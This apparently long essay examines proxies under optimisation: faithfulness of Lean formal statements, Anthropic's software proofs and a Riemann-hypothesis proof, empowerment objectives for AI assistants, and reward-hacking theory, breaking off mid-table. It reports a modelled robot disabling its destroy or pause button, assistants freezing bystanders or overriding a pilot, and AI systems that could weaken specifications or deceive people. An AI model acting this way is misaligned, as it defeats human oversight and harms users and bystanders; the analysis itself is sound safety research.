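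Errors in a problem's formal statement are dangerous when they make the problem easier, because searching for proofs tends to select those errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 open problems are stated faithfully and 10 are accidentally made easier by a misstatement. An AI system that can solve 1 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 will produce ten valid proofs, nine of which are for the wrong problem. The 10% error rate in the collection becomes 90% among the solved problems.

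### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, on problem 124, and it produced a Lean proof on its own.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List the powers of each base:

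- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The lists include the 1s in the version that Aristotle solved. The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly some of the next powers too, and requires that the bases have no common factor.

With the 1s included, a short argument is enough:

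1. Take any entry N. In the list for base d, the entries smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the usual formula for a sum of powers.
2. Add these totals over all the bases. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1, the smaller entries add up to at least N − 1.
3. So no entry is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every whole number is then a sum of distinct entries.

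Without the 1s, the total in step 2 falls by one for each base, and the argument breaks down.

In a discussion among Lean users, archived in the Zulip Chat Archive as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem Erdős had asked, but thought the problem was about as hard as a competition question. Erdős and three coauthors had posed the harder version in the original 1996 paper. The easier one appeared in two obscure collections of problems that Erdős published alone in 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as likewise saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

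The Lean statement accurately translated what Erdős had written in 1997, but that version was easier than the problem mathematicians cared about. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public collection of formal conjectures, now states the two versions separately and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier one.

In another case from the same collection, the formal statement was wrong. *Sidon sets* are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. Erdős had asked about extending them in arithmetic modulo v, where only remainders after division by v matter. The Lean version accidentally allowed v = 0, which turns the question into one about ordinary integers. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) describes how the mathematicians who noticed this used ChatGPT to write thousands of lines of messy Lean proof.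 They carefully checked only the statement, the one part Lean could not check.

### How often formal statements are faithful

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts the errors found in that collection by cause. Misunderstandings of Lean's conventions, such as the inclusion of 0 in the natural numbers, account for 103 of them (35.4%). Others come from the sources, for instance when a typo spreads from one paper to the next. Of the 227 textbook statements in the benchmark *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction.

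Machine translation adds errors of its own, and estimates of how many vary widely:

- An earlier project, FormalMATH, rejected 60.7% of the machine-written statements that Lean could read because their meaning was wrong, according to *Lean-GAP* (2026).
- A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed in meaning.
- *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used an AI judge to compare three sets of translations with their textbooks. It rated 54%, 73% and 82% of them as logically equivalent to the original. Some of the rest were stronger than the original, which does no harm, but a recurring fault was an added condition that made the result weaker. The judge also made mistakes, because it did not know some of Mathlib's conventions.
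- In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four human experts checked a system that translates whole research papers and proves their results. They judged 473 of 494 statements faithful, or 95.7%.

These studies used different material and different judges, so their results do not show a trend. The *Paper2Lean* result is impressive, but all 21 of its errors were in files that Lean had accepted, with no missing proofs. The errors were spread over seven of the 20 papers, so a reader who needs every statement in a paper to be right would have had a problem with about a third of them. The system could also revise a statement while working on its proof, and narrowing a claim is one way to make it provable.

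Formal code can also cover less than its readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 of those 290 whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does, but readers can easily take "comes with a Lean proof" to mean that the main theorem was checked.

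Good figures for software are scarcer. The audit of SpecGuard's proofs gives some indication, but it concerned contradictions between short texts, not specifications of whole programs. The typical weakness is that a specification omits a requirement. For example, a programmer might specify only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

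Writing better specifications matters more as proofs become easier to produce. *Eureka* (2026), a free public service that runs on an open AI model, solved 850 of 866 program-verification tasks in a set of benchmarks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing what to prove. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the benchmark results support it.

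### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The largest recent attempt to prove properties of ordinary software is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

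The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running code on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Small test programs pass each input to the library. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than 2 to the power 500 million under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that every input under that size leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years, and fixed some before completing the proofs.

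This improves security, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. But people usually mean much more by "secure". A program can run without crashing and still accept every password, send out a secret encryption key, or return a blank picture for every image it reads. An AI system that was free to change a library could also satisfy the property by making the program exit as soon as it starts. There is no sign that Claude did this, but the proofs alone would not reveal it, so someone has to look at the patches to know.

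The guarantee is also limited as a statement about crashes. It covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and it applies to a formal model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most servers and many personal computers have x86 processors, and a library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model. Leip's team has published a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the x86 gap may close before the others do.

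The project did avoid a common weakness by working on compiled code. When an AI system translates source code into Lean and proves something about the translation, the translation may behave differently from the original code. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an Anthropic engineer who used this method on one of the company's products and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They consider it an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct.

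Anthropic introduces its project by calling for ways to "prove that code is free of bugs", which is more than these proofs achieve. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". McDermott's advice would also help here. If the property were called "exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes" instead of "security", nobody would think it meant that their passwords were protected.

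### The Riemann hypothesis

Working with Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and he published the proof on 20 November 2026. No person could read it all, but the Lean community was able to certify it as correct within a day because the statement of the hypothesis was short and other people had already written it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely connected to the distribution of primes. Under the hypothesis, if zeta is 0 at a number s, and s is not one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The version in Mathlib takes only a few lines and adds the condition that s is not 1, where zeta is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value.

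Those few lines depend on the definition of zeta, which is easy to get wrong. Many introductions define the function by an infinite series that converges only where the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathlib assigns 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, so this definition would make the function 0 at every other s, and the hypothesis would be false. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the correct definition that Mathlib uses and the formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper appeared 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll also used the definition to prove other known theorems, which would have been difficult if it had been wrong.

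The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how outsiders confirmed that the proof was about this statement. They put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. This ruled out the possibility that someone had changed a definition while keeping the wording of the statement.

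The release also proved a more general result about related functions, for which Alpöge had to supply part of the statement himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines all the statements by removing one clause at a time. In two of them, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would include genuine zeros that are not on the line, making the statement false. A reader can check twenty lines this way but could not check 17 million.

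### Why a short statement makes the proxy safer

A proxy is *grounded* if there is a stated reason why raising it, by the means open to the optimiser, also serves the intended value. Proof checking is grounded if people choose the statement to be proved before the search begins. The AI system can then change only the proof, and any proof that a sound checker accepts, however long or strange, establishes the statement. A reward model has no such guarantee, so a rare kind of answer can get a high score without being good. More optimisation pressure can produce stranger proofs, but it cannot widen the gap between the statement and what people meant by it, which they can examine before the search begins.

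The separation must be enforced because an AI system that can edit the statement can make it easier to prove. *Eureka* uses a tool called Comparator, which rebuilds the user's original statements in a new project and confirms that they are unchanged. It rejects proofs with missing parts or extra axioms, then replays the remaining proofs in the kernel.

A short formal statement can still be hard to check if its definitions are long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. In 2026 the company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have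 checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. Its author considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

Axiom's proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left a real group out, the theorem would have been false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would have made the theorem easier to prove. If one entry on the list described every simple group, the proof would take a single line. The length of Axiom's proof makes an error that crude unlikely, but someone still has to read the definitions to rule out a smaller one.

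## Human agency measured by control over future states

People who want an AI system's help with their lives usually can't specify exactly what they want, as a mathematician asking for a proof can, and their goals change. Some researchers have therefore suggested that AI systems should increase people's control over what happens next and let them choose their own goals. The intended value is human agency, and the proxy is *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly a person's actions can affect later states of the world.

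### Control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 by treating actions as messages that someone sends into the world. Let A be a person's actions over the next few steps and S the state of the world afterwards. The *mutual information* between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after the actions are known. Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce.

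Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with k doors, each leading to a different room. If she chooses at random, the uncertainty about where she will end up is log₂ k bits, and knowing her choice removes all of it. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ k, which is 1 bit for two doors and 3 bits for eight. If every door leads to the same room, her empowerment is 0. If there are two doors and each leads to the other door's room 10% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

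The formula ignores what the rooms contain, so a choice among eight prison cells scores 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight hotel rooms.

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information given how the person actually chooses, rather than the maximum over all the ways they could choose. It is easier to estimate, but it can give the same value to someone who has no choice and someone who has made up their mind. A woman who can use any of eight doors but always uses the same one has an empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of 0.

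### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that learns people's goals from their behaviour can get them wrong. For example, one assistant saw Alice eat vegetables and cooked more for her, wrongly assuming that she wanted them. An assistant that increases a person's empowerment, meaning their control over future states, doesn't need to know their goal. Unlocking a door helps a person if they want to go through it, and normally does no harm if they don't.

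Exact calculation is impractical in all but the simplest settings. With five possible moves at each step, there are nearly ten million ways to take ten steps. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two approximations that researchers have used to build assistants. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a model to represent states so that the mutual information is easier to estimate.

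Du and colleagues tested their assistant as a copilot in a video game where a human pilot has to land a spacecraft on the moon. The assistant helped when empowerment had a modest weight in its objective. When the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one on the ground, so hovering preserved the pilot's control over future states but prevented the pilot from landing.

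### Bystanders in a small room

The copilot had only one person to consider. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps her options open by reserving scarce meeting rooms, which leaves her colleagues with nowhere to meet. The assistant may know nothing about their plans. Its objective leaves out their control over their own day, even though they and the manager need the same rooms.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem with an assistant, the user it serves, and a bystander. They added up each person's effective empowerment over an episode, counting later steps slightly less. *Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's total with a reference assistant minus their total with the trained one. A positive difference means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

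Their theorem concerns *local trade-off actions*, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. Suppose the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant. The bystander ends up with less control overall if the losses from the extra actions exceed the bystander's gains from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. For instance, if ten extra trade-off actions each take away at least 0.3 bits, and the gains elsewhere are at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit.

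This follows almost directly from the assumption that the losses outweigh the gains, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's policy as well as on the surroundings. For example, a narrow passage that the assistant could block is harmless unless the assistant has a reason to block it.

To find out how often assistants have such a reason, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated rooms, each a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, and when either arrives, that person's goal moves to another square. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, and trained assistants with two objectives.

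One objective was the user's empowerment, and the other rewarded the assistant for helping the user reach the current goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, although their appendix indicates that the assistant could observe the goal directly. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

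| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly in the last two rows but not in the first two. More capability did not always increase disempowerment. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than one that had to stand beside a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

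Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant had little reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random.

This safety is weak because the lower rate comes from a simplification in the estimate, and the objective gives the bystander no weight. If developers accurately predicted where the bystander was heading instead of assuming the bystander moves at random, freezing might serve the assistant's objective after all.

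### Four ways to lose control

Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the most severe disempowerment and found a different cause at each level of capability.

- **Standing on the goal.** An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened when the assistant maximised empowerment but not when it pursued the user's goal.
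- **Making a bottleneck.** An assistant that could also pull boxes moved them away from the sides of the room to form a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user came towards it. This did not happen in every training run.
- **Leaving someone trapped.** In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere, but the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so it had no reason to. The bystander lost more under the goal objective, since the user's empowerment at least includes being able to reach the corner.
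- **Freezing.** The assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The baseline is misleading when the bystander is trapped. The reference assistant acts at random, so it sometimes moves the box by accident. A trained assistant that leaves the box alone therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, who would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The baseline also changes between rows of the table, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably sometimes do so. This makes the trained assistant look better by comparison, so the 96% is even more striking.

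The measurements are also cruder than the definition, because they count only how much a person's first move affects that person's own position three steps later if everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. The rooms are crowded and the generator starts the user hemmed in by boxes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real assistant would harm bystanders. But they are good evidence that an assistant can harm bystanders without any objective that favours harming them.

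An obvious way to protect the bystander is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

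The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established correct weighting. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell makes the much more ambitious claim that a superhuman AI could safely maximise human empowerment without learning a detailed model of human values.

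Cannell's argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Whether people want to write novels or explore other planets, they will do better with more health, knowledge, wealth and time. The further ahead they plan, the more their best first steps coincide. Empowerment estimates how good a position is for nearly any goal, so he considers it "maximally robust" against Goodhart's law.

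He adds that researchers already expect powerful AI systems to seek power for themselves. A system that can estimate its own empowerment and model other agents could also estimate theirs. A selfish AI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise, and most technical objections to the altruistic AI would apply equally to the selfish one.

Cannell's early evidence comes from Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained assistants to increase the number of states another agent could reach. In a maze, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and then got out of its way, without knowing where the reward was. But this worked only when the assistant planned far enough ahead. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the other agent from a tunnel that offered few options but had the reward at its end.

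### Wanting something other than options

Several readers replied that people want some things for their own sake; one noted that humans want to have fun and avoid suffering whether or not this makes them more powerful. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his ever using up that power, and would ideally persuade or rewrite him into someone who wanted only power. This mistakes a means for an end, and the result resembles the agent that stopped permanently one step short of its goal.

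Cannell accepts that his measure favours saving over spending, which is why he put "almost" in his title. He would use learned human values for short-term choices, such as whether to buy an expensive meal, and empowerment for the long term, where he thinks values are hardest to learn. Designers could also make the AI discount the future as much as people do, but if it discounted too steeply, the convergence he relies on would no longer hold.

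This reply deals with the meal but not, I think it is fair to object, with the end of the plan.

Instrumental convergence applies while people are gathering means. Their values matter most when they use those means, and at that point the novelist and the explorer want different things. The reader who raised the point about fun also noted that the values furthest from empowerment determine what kind of future people end up with.

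People also give up options on purpose. Tourists shut themselves in a submarine to see the deep ocean, and protesters chain themselves to trees. One reader gave examples like these and cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell answered that the game was too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing. This is plausible for the lander, but it means that the designers have to choose a horizon long enough that the AI doesn't hover and short enough that it doesn't hoard.

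The hardest version of this objection concerns a person who has lived a very long time and, after careful thought, decides to end her life. Cannell agrees that an AI that aimed only to empower her would never support that decision. He counts this in favour of his proposal, because he expects that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. His critics object that such an AI would overrule the people it is supposed to empower.

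The AI could also raise a person's empowerment by changing the person. Instead of gathering resources to give her, it might brainwash her into being better at gathering them herself, and nothing in the formula ranks the first option higher. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could produce wealth more efficiently than any brainwashed human. But he also expects that human minds would eventually become the limiting factor, and that the AI would then try to alter them, which he thinks would probably be in people's long-term interest. He finds it plausible that such an AI would want people to upload their minds to computers and reduce the biological population. Someone who does not already share his hopes for the future will see this as a reason to reject the objective.

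Finally, control is of little use to people who cannot predict what their actions will do. One reader imagined an AI that forces a man to type into a box, which encrypts his keystrokes and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. His channel capacity would be enormous, but he would almost certainly choose badly. Cannell gives a similar example: some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by the simple formula the money is practically yours. He concludes that a realistic measure must count only the actions a person could feasibly work out, and he expects powerful AI systems to solve this problem for their own planning. But an AI learns about its own abilities whenever it acts, and it could judge those well and still be wrong about what people can do.

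### Choices that are not one's own

A person can also keep all her options and still lose something that most people would call agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They state that this definition concerns what happens to the person, not her capacities.

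Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, and Claude gave them exact wording and told them how many hours to wait before sending it. They appeared to send the messages unchanged. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". None of them had lost the ability to write for themselves, and a more persuasive message may well have increased their influence over what happened next. Empowerment could therefore rise in the cases that worried the researchers.

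Such cases seem to be rare. The most common severe type, conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study mostly measured potential because transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so training on approval probably wouldn't correct the problem.

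### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair the measure by replacing control over states with the ability to attain goals. They state axioms for a good measure and work out which formulas satisfy them. The AI system considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without guessing what she actually wants. A goal is a set of states she would like the world to be in.

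The calculation has four stages:

1. **Capability.** For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if she wanted it, reduced slightly for each step of delay. It depends on how she, the robot and other people would really behave.
2. **Individual power.** A person's power in bits is I = log₂ Σ C(g)², where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2.
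3. **Power across people.** The total for a population is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers everyone and ξ, a positive number, sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful.
4. **Power over time.** The robot combines P across future moments and possible futures, with a penalty for uneven or uncertain power.

A person who can attain k goals with certainty has power log₂ k, as before. The measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Say she can choose between two coins, each leading to one of two outcomes that the other cannot produce. Her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for two certain outcomes, because her choice halves the possibilities. She can attain each of the four goals with probability 1/2, so her power under the new measure is log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0. This follows from an axiom called *Reliability Preference*, under which power increases when capability moves from a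 less attainable goal to a more attainable one.

The encrypted keyboard no longer scores well because capability depends on what people would really do. If a panel has 16 buttons, each with a different certain result, its channel capacity is 4 bits whether or not the buttons are labeled. When only those results count as goals, the new measure also gives 4 bits with labels. Without labels, a person has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the result she wants, so her power is log₂(16 × 1/256), or −4 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to label the buttons, and more generally to commit in advance to responding to people predictably.

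It also has a reason not to offer too many options. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as she is to pick any given alternative.

| Options | Empowerment in bits | Chance of getting the option she wants | New measure in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 91% | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 56% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9% | −0.2 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, while the new measure peaks at nine.

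### Protecting the least powerful

The formula for a population addresses the problem with adding up two people's empowerment. Under the axiom of *Inequality Aversion*, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as their positions don't reverse. *Limited Trade-Off* requires that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. *Disempowerment Focus* requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population doesn't change the total, so the robot gets almost no credit for making very powerful people more powerful.

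Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, and the robot can take away one person's bit to raise the other's power to 5 bits. The sum of their power would rise from 2 to 5 bits, so a robot maximising the sum would do it. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's total would fall from 0 to about −0.04, and it would fall however much the other person gained.

With ξ = 1, however, this guarantee covers a trade with only one other person. If two others who start with 1 bit each could gain enough, the robot would take the first person's last bit. In general, the guarantee holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but a designer who wanted individual rights to hold in a large population would need a ξ much higher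 than 1.

### Obeying, eventually

No axiom fully answers the objection that people want some things for their own sake. A goal that someone has attained counts as 1 in the formula, and a goal she can attain for certain in the next step counts as almost 1. The formula therefore assigns more power to a woman in a corridor with eight open doors than to one who has entered the room she wanted and cannot leave.

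The new measure still gives the robot a reason to let her go in. Her capability depends on how the robot will behave, and if it always kept her in the corridor, she could not attain any goal that required entering a room. For the same reason, a copilot that never allowed a landing would lower the pilot's power. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to delay irreversible actions and ask for confirmation, but eventually obey.

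Suppose a person gives a robot the wrong command 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, and a failed confirmation sends her back to the start. Her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot should ask once.

In a model where people can pause or destroy the robot, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it estimates that it is very useful or expects people to press the button often. In one set of simulations, it left the pause button working only if it expected people to press it less than about one time in eleven. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness would therefore be harder to stop.

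The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. That would increase their power in Heitzig and Potham's sense but disempower them in Sharma and colleagues' sense. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception, though they think it is unclear whether these behaviours are undesirable, since the robot would engage in them only when doing so increased human power as the formula measures it. That reasoning holds only if the formula is right, which is the point in dispute.

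### What the robot must know about people

The robot does not need to know people's actual goals, but it needs a model of how they would act under each possible goal. The model must cover how often people make mistakes, what habits and social norms they follow, and what they expect of others. If it overestimates people's abilities, the robot will credit them with power they cannot use. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, which would lead the robot into wishful thinking.

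Someone must also decide what counts as a separate goal. If the list has one entry for seeing a doctor and fifty for different flavours of ice cream, opening an ice-cream shop will look much more empowering than opening a clinic. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may have many more variations than others. They propose treating each state in the robot's model as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. The measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, so they recommend that the robot not maximise it fully.

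The 2026 paper contains proofs and small theoretical examples but no experiments. The 2025 version, which used a similar formula, includes one test. A robot shared a small grid with a simulated human whose goal was behind a locked door, and the robot did not know the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but an assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment might well have done the same. The grid also had only one human, so the experiment could not test whether the objective protects bystanders.

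## What a proxy must satisfy to be maximised safely

Of the seven measures examined so far, only proof checking comes with a clear guarantee. Designers who use any of the others need to check some other condition before letting an optimiser maximise the measure. The strictest candidate is that the proxy and the true utility never disagree about which of two policies is better.

### Agreement about which policy is better

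Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this condition for reinforcement learning. For a policy π, let J₁(π) be the average total true reward it earns and J₂(π) the average total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. An optimiser can then raise the proxy by any route without lowering the true reward.

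One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward, and the robot's total is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
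| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

The first proxy omits the kitchen and is still unhackable, because one omitted room can never outweigh a one-room difference in the score. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has a higher proxy score (0.6 versus 0) but a lower true reward (0.6 versus 1).

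Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Across all *stochastic* policies, meaning those that may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and is therefore useless.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the true reward and the proxy are each like height on an evenly sloping hillside. Unless the two hillsides slope in exactly the same direction, some steps raise the proxy and lower the true reward. An agent that can vary its frequencies continuously can always take such a step. Restricting it to policies that come close to the highest proxy score, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent this, because these sets also leave room for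 small steps in every direction.

Apart from trivial cases, every finite set of policies allows an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without contradicting it. This is possible because a finite set has gaps between its policies. As the proxy's slope turns gradually away from the true one, two policies must tie before they can change places in the ranking. At the first tie, the proxy has not yet reversed the order of any two policies.

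Such a proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it only turns differences between policies into ties and never separates policies that tie under the true reward. Few simplifications may be possible. Skalse and colleagues examined a small world with two states, two actions and four non-random policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of those policies. For each of the 12, a simplification can make only one particular pair of policies tie, and any reward that makes three policies tie makes all four tie.

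Calling a proxy hackable is a much weaker criticism than it sounds, though. In the last row of the table, a robot that fully maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best result for the owner. The disagreement matters only if the robot is limited, for example by a battery that lets it clean either the kitchen or the two smaller rooms. The definition also counts disagreements about policies that score badly on the proxy but would do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so such disagreements seldom matter.

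In a 2022 study, Alexander Pan and others built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem alone could not have predicted which five, because it implies that nearly any imperfect proxy is hackable. It does rule out agreement in ordering as a practical safety condition for most agents, so designers need to ask how much the proxy and the intended value disagree, and where.

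### One wrong state in four

The fragility model of Cross and colleagues suggests that a proxy offers little protection even if it gives the right value nearly everywhere. In the model's simplest form, the world has a finite number of states, which people value on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training gives an agent its own values on the same scale and guarantees only that they differ from people's in at most a share β of the states. The agent then moves the world towards the states it values most. Its values are *catastrophic* if the expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power grows, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

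If people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test once β allows a single error. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent controls two switches at a junction, one for each of two approaching trains.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
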